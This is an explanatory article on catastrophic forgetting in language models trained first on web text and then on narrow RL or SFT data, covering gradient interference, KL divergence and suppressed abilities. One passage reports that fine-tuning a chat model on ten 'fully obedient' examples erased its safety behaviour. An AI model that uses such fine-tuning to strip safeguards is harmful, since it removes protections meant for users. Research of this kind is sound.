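# Catastrophic forgetting and instability when language models trained on internet text are trained on narrow reinforcement learning data

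## Internet text, reinforcement learning data and what forgetting means

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on something new destroys an ability it already had. Large language models are at risk because they are trained in stages, first for a very long time on internet text and then on a much narrower set of scored tasks, such as math problems or programming exercises. The later stage can make a model better at those tasks but worse at others. For example, a model that improves at algebra may lose some general knowledge or stop following formatting instructions. The narrow training can also be unstable, meaning that the run itself breaks down and performance falls even on the tasks it targets.

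### Origins of the idea

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts one of their experiments. They taught a small network the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then they taught it the 17 facts that involve a two, with no further practice on the ones. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items in sequence. Researchers had expected some interference, since people show it too, but the speed surprised them. In an older experiment by Barnes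 and Underwood, people who memorised one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forgot the first list only gradually.

McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff attributed the forgetting to such a network keeping everything in one shared set of weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. This sharing also lets the network generalise, so removing it would weaken that ability. The general trade-off is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, explain that a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets what it stored before, while one with too much stability cannot take in anything new. Freezing every weight, for example, would prevent forgetting completely but also stop the network from learning.

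French reports that when McRae and Hetherington pretrained networks on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. The new examples resembled the old ones, so learning them disturbed little. Internet pretraining is somewhat similar on a much larger scale, so there is some reason to expect milder forgetting in language models than in the networks studied in 1989, at least when the new material resembles the old.

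### How a language model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of an online course on the subject, describes the basic loop. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model predicts the next one, and repeating the step produces a whole answer. The probability of a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ is therefore a product:

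$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model gives real text a higher probability. It does this by reducing a loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next token in the text. The loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one given probability 0.01. The pretraining loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the sum of these losses over the tokens in a text, averaged over texts.

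Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this loss and changes the data. The model now sees prompts with example answers, and, as Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, explains, only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the example answers. The model produces its own, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses next to each other, here written for a single prompt and with slightly different symbols:

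$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over answers; training then averages each loss over all the prompts. The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In SFT the answers come from $\pi_{\text{data}}$, which stands for whoever wrote the examples: people, or some other model. In RL they come from $\pi$ itself, and each such answer, or sequence of actions, is a rollout. The factor $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than the average for the same prompt. Where $A$ is positive,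 lowering the loss raises the probability of the answer; where it is negative, the update pushes the answer down. (The gradient acts only on the log-probability. It does not pass through the sampling.)

GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples several rollouts for one prompt and calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its own. If four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. GRPO then rescales these advantages by the spread of the scores. If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

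RL data are on-policy when the current version of the model produced them, and off-policy when people, other models or older versions of the same model did. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, researchers who train models on human preferences use "on-policy" more loosely, applying it also to answers from the checkpoint they started with.

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It is 0.69 for an even choice between two answers and 0.06 when one of them has 99% of the probability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87%, so pass@k at large $k$ can detect abilities that a single attempt almost never shows. Over a set of problems, it measures the model's solution coverage.

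### Distance between two models

The standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over all possible answers $y$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero only when the two are identical, and it depends on the order. Take a prompt with two possible answers. The base model, meaning the model before the training in question, gives each of them 50%. After training, one answer has 99% and the other 1%. Forward KL averages over the fixed distribution, here the base model:

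$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

Reverse KL averages over the model in training:

$$0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

If training reduces the second answer's probability to zero, forward KL goes to infinity, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69. Forward KL therefore becomes very large when a model stops doing something the base model did. Reverse KL stays small because it is averaged over the trained model's answers, which no longer include the lost one.

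Ordinary training uses both directions of KL divergence. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, shows that the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the example data to the model plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. RL samples from the model instead, and many RL recipes add a reverse KL penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model.

### Web text beside narrow RL data

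Internet text covers a much broader range of subjects than RL data. Pretraining runs use tens of trillions of tokens on every subject people write about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, describes next-token prediction as a huge ensemble of small tasks, most of them very odd, all practised at once. An RL run, by contrast, may contain only mathematics questions. The newest runs are much broader than those in most controlled experiments, however. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts current practice at about a million environments, meaning tasks with their own scoring. RL has also grown relative to pretraining. It took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Reflection's Beam in October 2026. Each environment still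 needs some way to score the outcome, which excludes much of what web text covers.

The two kinds of data also differ in who wrote them. People wrote most of the web text, so training on it pushes the model towards their phrasing, even phrasing it would never have produced. In RL, the model writes the answers it trains on, so every token in them already had a fair probability before the update.

RL also provides much less training signal per token than pretraining, which corrects the model at every token. An RL rollout of thousands of tokens may receive only a single mark, right or wrong. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of fine-tuning experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that RL provides about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning. One of its runs used roughly 10,000 problems with 32 samples each. At one bit per sample, the entire run provided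 about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

Those 40 kilobytes could still do a lot of damage, because the one score multiplies the gradient of every token in the rollout, so a few bits steer a large update. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfection within hundreds or thousands of steps, and that a small change in a large model's weights can change its behaviour a lot. It attributes this speed to the few bits all concerning the rewarded task, whereas most of what next-token prediction teaches is irrelevant to that task. If so, the signal also does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities.

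Pretraining also repeats its data less than RL does, because the corpus is so large that a model sees a typical document only once or a few times. RL uses the same prompts many times, sampling new answers each time. Thinking Machines counts 10,400 steps in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, with 32 questions per step and 16 samples per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

A web corpus stays the same during training, but RL data come from the model itself, so each update changes the data for the next one. An update that makes the model worse can also make the next data worse, and training on those data can degrade the model further.

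### Measuring what a model has lost

Researchers usually test for forgetting by scoring a model on benchmarks unrelated to the new task before and after training. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Their unrelated benchmarks were HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (short programs).

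Drops on such tests are hard to compare between methods unless the new-task scores are matched in some way, because a model that has learned nothing new has usually forgotten nothing either. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, plotted new-task accuracy against scores on the old benchmarks, and compared the best trade-off each method could reach. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with RL kept more of their old abilities than models trained with SFT.

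Average scores can also hide losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, and they count individual questions. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that the model got right before training and wrong after. Backward transfer is the reverse, wrong before and right after. On multiple-choice tests some of these flips are luck, so they subtract the number that guessing would produce. With $k$ options, and accuracy $a_{\text{pre}}$ before and $a_{\text{post}}$ after, that is

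$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

The fraction estimates the share of questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the bracket is the share it got wrong afterwards. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 12% of the questions flip from right to wrong and another 12% flip from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of all questions flipping from right to wrong, which leaves 9% of all questions as real losses.

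The correction makes the crude assumption that a model either has the answer or picks among the options with equal probability. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so two runs of an unchanged model would probably show a few flips on questions it usually gets right.

A model may also answer wrongly because the prompt no longer brings out knowledge it still has. Harmon and colleagues saw this in models with extra training on code. When asked who was president, such a model might reply and then continue into program code, with the answer somewhere inside. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. In older work, Hetherington and Seidenberg tested for hidden knowledge by measuring "savings", the time a network needs to relearn what it seems to have lost, and often found that it relearned very quickly. French adds that later work also found deeper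 losses. The choice of benchmarks further limits what is known about forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026), which proposes broader testing, observes that most studies of forgetting after pretraining look mainly at factual knowledge, and that those testing robustness or reasoning tend to treat each in isolation.

### Three things people call mixing

Researchers speak of "mixing" web data with RL for three different arrangements, and evidence about one doesn't automatically carry over to another.

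Training a language model on internet text and reinforcement learning (RL) data usually means training in stages, with web text first, then a middle stage, then RL. No single update uses both web text and RL data, so nothing in the RL stage preserves what the model learned from web text. The stages have become less distinct. According to Lambert, the middle stage now combines the best web text with worked reasoning, and it is unclear whether any base model still has almost no reasoning training.

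Mixing can also mean putting both kinds of data into one batch, so that each update is a compromise between them. This is called replay when the added data come from earlier training data or imitate them.

The remaining arrangement adds a term to the loss. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained on human preferences, is the classic case. Lambert gives the extra term, which rewards the model for keeping pretraining text probable. Written as a loss, the total is

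$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\pi)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the old objective and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ runs over pretraining text. The purpose was to repair losses on public language benchmarks. A batch that combines rollouts with web text under the next-token loss comes to nearly the same sum, with the proportions of the batch doing the work of $\gamma$. The two come apart when the replayed data are old RL tasks with their own rewards, or when the added term contains no old data at all. The KL penalty is a term of that second sort: it adds $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. It normally compares the two models only on the prompts of the new task, so a model could stay close to its reference on algebra and still drift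 on questions that the run never asks.

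## How training on narrow data overwrites earlier abilities

A model can get worse at questions that don't appear in a training run, because every update changes weights that the model also uses to answer those questions. The harm from a single update depends on how the gradient for the old task aligns with the gradient for the new one.

### One gradient step

Call the loss on the old task $L_{\text{old}}$ and the loss on the new task $L_{\text{new}}$. The gradient of a loss has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises when that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ a short way against the gradient of the new loss, $g_{\text{new}}$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far:

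$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$$

For a small step, the old loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta') - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \;\approx\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot (\theta' - \theta) \;=\; -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

Practising the new task also improves the old one if the dot product is positive, but raises the old task's loss if the dot product is negative. The same holds for RL, where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the RL loss.

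Suppose a model has only two weights, an old gradient of (1, 2), a new gradient of (2, −3) and a learning rate of 0.01. The dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = −4, so a step on the new data alone raises the old loss by 0.04. It lowers the new loss by 0.01 × (4 + 9) = 0.13. If replay fills half the batch with old data, the step follows the average of the two gradients, (1.5, −0.5). The old loss then falls by 0.005 and the new loss by 0.045, about a third as much as it fell with new data alone.

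All the conflict in the example comes from the second weight, where the gradients have opposite signs. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) split the dot product this way for every weight in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They had each model answer a benchmark, fine-tuned it on the questions it got wrong, and checked which questions it had previously got right but now missed. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B learned 127 questions and forgot 193. About half of its weights were in conflict, but their contributions totalled 1,242 in magnitude, against 710 for the rest.

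Yang and colleagues also ranked the old questions whose dot product with the new data was negative. Qwen2.5 7B forgot 36.0% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the least negative third. The gap was similarly wide in most of their tests, but it was small for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%). When they updated only the weights where the gradients agreed, the models forgot nothing, but this method requires access to the old questions during training.

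The dot product can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining drives the average gradient of the old loss towards zero, which makes the average dot product small too, and yet pretrained models forget. (Individual questions still have gradients of their own, which cancel in the average.) The next term of the expansion matters here:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \;\approx\; -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\; g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{new}}$$

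$H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, measures how steeply that loss curves. Near a minimum the loss curves upwards or stays flat in every direction, so moving away from the minimum cannot lower the old loss, and any increase grows with the square of the distance. Some remedies estimate this curvature with Fisher information to decide which weights to protect.

### Why narrow data make it worse

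When an update damages an ability during pretraining, training on later examples soon repairs it. Narrow data lack most of those examples, but different abilities still share weights, so training on the narrow task can damage other abilities without repairing them.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a theory of forgetting on this sharing in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*. A model stores features, which are roughly concepts, as directions in its internal activations. It has far more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and reading one feature picks up a little of others. This interference does little harm on web text because two given features are rarely active together. If each is independently active on 1% of tokens, both are active on only 0.01%. In narrow data, the same few features are active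 together almost all the time. The model can then merge two of them into one direction with almost no loss of performance on the new task.

The harm appears later, on an ordinary prompt that involves only one of the merged features. The model now registers each feature at half strength, and the signal from the absent one can make it predict the wrong next token. The derivation assumes that each feature has its own virtual row of weights, which real networks don't have, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

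Narrow data does not seem to be the only cause of forgetting, because broader fine-tuning data does not clearly reduce the damage. *CapTrack* compared training on legal data with training on Tulu 3, a large general collection of instructions and preferences, and found no consistent advantage for the general data. Models trained on Tulu 3 lost slightly more ability in mathematics and reasoning but were less affected by changes in how a prompt was written. The comparison is limited because even Tulu 3 is much narrower than the web.

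The lack of old examples also has a more specific effect, which Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced to the output embeddings. These are rows of weights, one for each token in the vocabulary, that turn the model's final activation $h$ into token probabilities. If the next token in the training text is $y$, the gradient on the row $w_t$ of token $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y]\big)\, h$$

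where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others. A token that never occurs in the new data therefore only ever gets pushed down. Each push is tiny, because $p_t$ is tiny. But Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which turns a tiny push that always has the same sign into a full-sized step.

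Han and colleagues trained five models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at English and code. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without hurting the models' Korean. When the new data were English instructions, freezing the whole output layer prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models, so the benefit of freezing depends on tokens being missing from the new data.

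This effect is probably small for RL on English mathematics problems. GRPO should also weaken it, since a rollout with a negative advantage pushes the absent tokens up instead of down.

Training repeatedly on similar problems produces more weight updates in the same direction than training on varied text does, and these updates add up. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, point out that Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, $\eta$, per step. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ if every step has the same sign, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if the signs are random. Over 10,000 steps, these distances are 10,000$\eta$ and 100$\eta$.

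The learning rate may matter more than any of this. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU twice, with different learning rates and batch sizes. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 128, its MMLU score rose by 9.3 points, but its average on five other benchmarks fell by 33.0. With a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, its MMLU score rose by 12.1 points and its average on the other benchmarks rose by about half a point. This comparison changes both settings at once, but in a wider sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, forgetting grew with the learning rate, and smaller batches did not increase it at low rates.

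Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate can cause more forgetting, even at the same training loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of 1 billion parameters at several rates and compared them at equal training loss. The models trained at higher rates scored worse on general tests, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model. Lengthening a single step increased the rotation proportionally but brought diminishing reductions in training loss, so larger steps caused more rotation for the same reduction in loss.

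A lower learning rate can also cause more forgetting, as *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports for short runs on Qwen3-14B-Base. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and to 40.5% at $1 \times 10^{-5}$. A second epoch at the lower rate barely improved the score. A low rate is still a good default, but general abilities need checking even when it is used.

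### Lost, or no longer triggered

An ability that seems lost may be gone, or it may only be suppressed, meaning that the prompt no longer brings it out. The difference matters in practice because a few examples may be enough to bring a suppressed ability back.

The clearest demonstration is in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, by Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday and a university. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and afterwards about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. During those steps, the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions, much as in the two-weight example.

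To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This retraining did not teach the answers to the test questions, so a model without the facts would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retrained from step 150, and 96% when retrained from the end of the last stage. It had kept almost all the facts but no longer produced them in response to such questions.

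The same happened in a real chat model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a fully obedient persona cut its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had earlier attributed part of the problem to task inference, which is how a model works out from a prompt what task to perform. Luo and colleagues list that work among studies that recovered suppressed abilities with different prompts or found them in a model's hidden representations.

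Later work suggests that narrow training first suppresses an ability and causes real loss only if it goes on long enough. Luo and colleagues trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but they could still interpret them in a prompt for a long time, and their internal representations of those rules began to decay only after orders of magnitude more steps. An eight-layer model trained on English and French, and then on English alone, behaved similarly. It stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training. Until about step 100, a little French text restored the language at once, but later relearning became much harder.

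Suppression and real loss also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The time to suppression grew in proportion to $1/\eta$, as expected when steps all push in one direction. The time to real loss grew in proportion to $1/\eta^2$, as expected when random noise in the updates slowly accumulates. At a tenth of the learning rate, a model therefore needs ten times as many steps to change its behaviour by the same amount, but a hundred times as many to lose the underlying representation. This would help explain why models trained at low learning rates usually forget less. These experiments all used supervised training on small models, and nobody has shown that RL follows the same two laws.

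Larger models also show signs of suppression. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at their highest learning rate, scores on tasks with free-form answers, such as code and mathematics, fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8. The model probably kept much of its knowledge but became worse at writing usable answers, although the two groups of tests cover different subjects.

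*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attached a small side network to fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the fine-tuned weights unchanged. The models then reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on general benchmarks. The side network adds only about 0.13% more parameters, so most of what it restored must still have been in the model. Some damage is harder to reverse. Han and colleagues recovered under 5% of the forgetting by editing the drifted output rows after training, though freezing such rows during training had prevented much of it.

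### Damage to individual attention heads

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues looked for the damage inside the network and compared SFT with RL in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions and examined its 576 attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another.

Their method finds the heads that a model uses for a task. They run the model on a question and on an altered version of it, for example with a different molecule or with the answer options swapped. Then they blend the activations of each head $h$ from the two runs:

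$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\, a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\, a_h^{\text{source}}$$

Here "base" means the original question and "source" means the altered one. The mask $m_h$ runs from 0, which leaves the head's activation unchanged, to 1, which replaces it completely. An optimiser searches for masks that change the model's answer to the target answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The heads with masks near 1 form the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues repeated the search in the base model, the SFT model and the RL model, and counted a head as damaged if its mask had dropped.

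| | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit (base model: 297) | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of the base circuit kept | 52% | 68% |
| Share kept after epoch 1, high-scoring runs | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| Share kept after epoch 2, high-scoring runs | 59.0% | 72.5% |

The two methods did similar damage at low scores on the chemistry task, but the difference grew as scores rose. SFT learned the task faster. Neither method disproportionately affected the heads that the base model depended on most.

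Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the RL model kept more of its old abilities even though its outputs on the old tasks had moved further from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. They conclude that output KL alone does not fully predict forgetting, which qualifies Shenfeld and colleagues' account. But they do not publish the KL values or benchmark scores behind this claim, so it is hard to judge.

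The comparison is also limited because RL started from the SFT model, so the study compares SFT with SFT followed by RL, not two methods applied to the same starting model. The circuits are those for chemistry, the new task, and their link to forgotten common sense or coding is only a correlation. A random set of 265 of the 576 heads would contain 46% of the base circuit on average, so the 52% overlap for SFT is barely above chance. Either SFT rearranged the circuit almost completely or the method for finding circuits is noisy, and repeating the search on the unchanged model would show which.

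The study covers one model and one training task, so its results may not carry over to other models or tasks. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that the same method could change the internals of different models in different ways. One method, ORPO, cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, but SmolLM3-3B's only from 4.84 to 4.70.

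## Why learning from the model's own outputs forgets less

RL usually makes a model forget less than SFT does because it trains the model on answers it could already produce. These tend to change the model's behaviour less than answers that a person or another model wrote. Experiments on models of 1 to 14 billion parameters support this fairly well. It is less clear how to measure the change in behaviour, and whether its size determines how much a model forgets.

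### Equal scores, unequal forgetting

The best-known comparison is *RL's Razor*, which Shenfeld and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. For the RL runs, they used GRPO on the language models and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, on the robot model, all without a KL penalty.

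For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the math solutions, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and another robot model provided the demonstrations of picking up a can. Shenfeld and colleagues kept only successful attempts, so wrong examples can't explain the forgetting from training on these tasks.

As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. SFT did worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT runs with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with better general scores but showed the same trade-off between new and old abilities.

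The models' internal activations showed a similar gap. On random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task, the RL model's representations had a similarity of 0.94 to the base model's, where 1 would mean no change. An SFT model with similar new-task accuracy had a similarity of 0.56.

### Distance as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. This takes hundreds of training runs, which would require too much compute with language models, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The task therefore has many equally good solutions, as most language tasks do.

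The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. It then trained on the digits alone, and the drop in its accuracy on clothing measured forgetting. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity, while SFT trained the network on one arbitrary set of correct labels, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit.

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the base model to the new one, KL(base‖new), measured on the digits. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

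| Change between base and new model | R² in the toy task |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(base‖new) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(new‖base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Hidden activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Results from RL and from SFT fell on the same curve, and so did results from SFT with different labels. This is surprising, because the measurement doesn't involve the clothing pictures at all. For the language models, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues blame noisy estimates for the looser fit. (They also looked at how many weights each method changes, and attribute the sparse updates that others had seen in RL to low-precision arithmetic.)

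If forgetting depends on distance from the base model rather than on the algorithm, SFT should forget little when its labels keep the model close to the base. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the label distribution for ParityMNIST that is closest to the base model among all those that are always correct. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL. They also ran SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL, and its trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting matched that of RL. The harm from SFT therefore depends on which answers it trains towards, rather than on the SFT loss itself.

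Other experiments only partly support the link between forgetting and distance from the base model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scored lower on safety and helpfulness as their KL divergence from the base model grew, but that larger models' scores fell less.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a clearer exception from a small experiment. An SFT model and a model trained by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades each token of the student's own answers, drifted almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT model's retention ratio was 0.83 and the distilled model's was 0.95. An RL model drifted just as far and forgot almost nothing. The experiment used a different measure of distance, maximum mean discrepancy, so it doesn't directly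 contradict the KL result, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues had the same doubt about KL itself.

### Own answers or negative examples

RL's advantage could come from training on the model's own answers or from pushing wrong answers down. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry with four methods:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
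|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the model itself | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the current model and reinforces only the correct ones. SimPO, a preference-training method, raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one. 1–0 REINFORCE had nearly the same trade-off as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, also reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. On this task, therefore, training on the model's own answers protected its old abilities, and negative examples made little difference.

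*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT data contain many "confident conflicts", where the model is almost certain of one token but the example has another. A model's own rollouts contain few of these, because each sampled token was either likely or came at a point where the model was unsure. This difference may partly explain why rollouts cause less forgetting, since conflicts produce strong gradients when the model gives the example's token so little probability. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting in a pilot test.

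Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct examples can still cause forgetting, because the model also learns their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier that can express each correct answer in several styles. When the SFT examples use some styles more than others, learning that pattern can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and so break earlier predictions. Exact RL updates do not introduce a preference between styles if the model starts without one. The proof covers only single-token answers, but the concern seems reasonable for longer ones, which contain far more style to copy.

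### Why RL tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for RL to end up near the base model. Take a prompt with four possible answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Base model | Wrong answers removed | Labels always pick C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | yes | 0.30 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | yes | 0.15 | 1/3 | 1 |
| D | no | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Sampling from the base model and throwing away the wrong answers leaves B and C in their old proportions, two to one. Each of them is now 1/0.45 times as likely as before, so the distance from the base model is

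$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{2/3}{0.30} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log\frac{1/3}{0.15} = \log\frac{1}{0.45} \approx 0.80$$

No policy that is always correct can come closer. An even split between B and C gives a distance of 0.86. If the SFT labels are always C, the model has to move to a distance of $\log(1/0.15)$, or 1.90, with no gain in accuracy over the even split.

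In Shenfeld and colleagues' analysis, each policy-gradient step moves the model towards its own current distribution with the wrong answers removed. Repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(new‖base). The proof assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient set that neural networks don't generally form. They acknowledge this and offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

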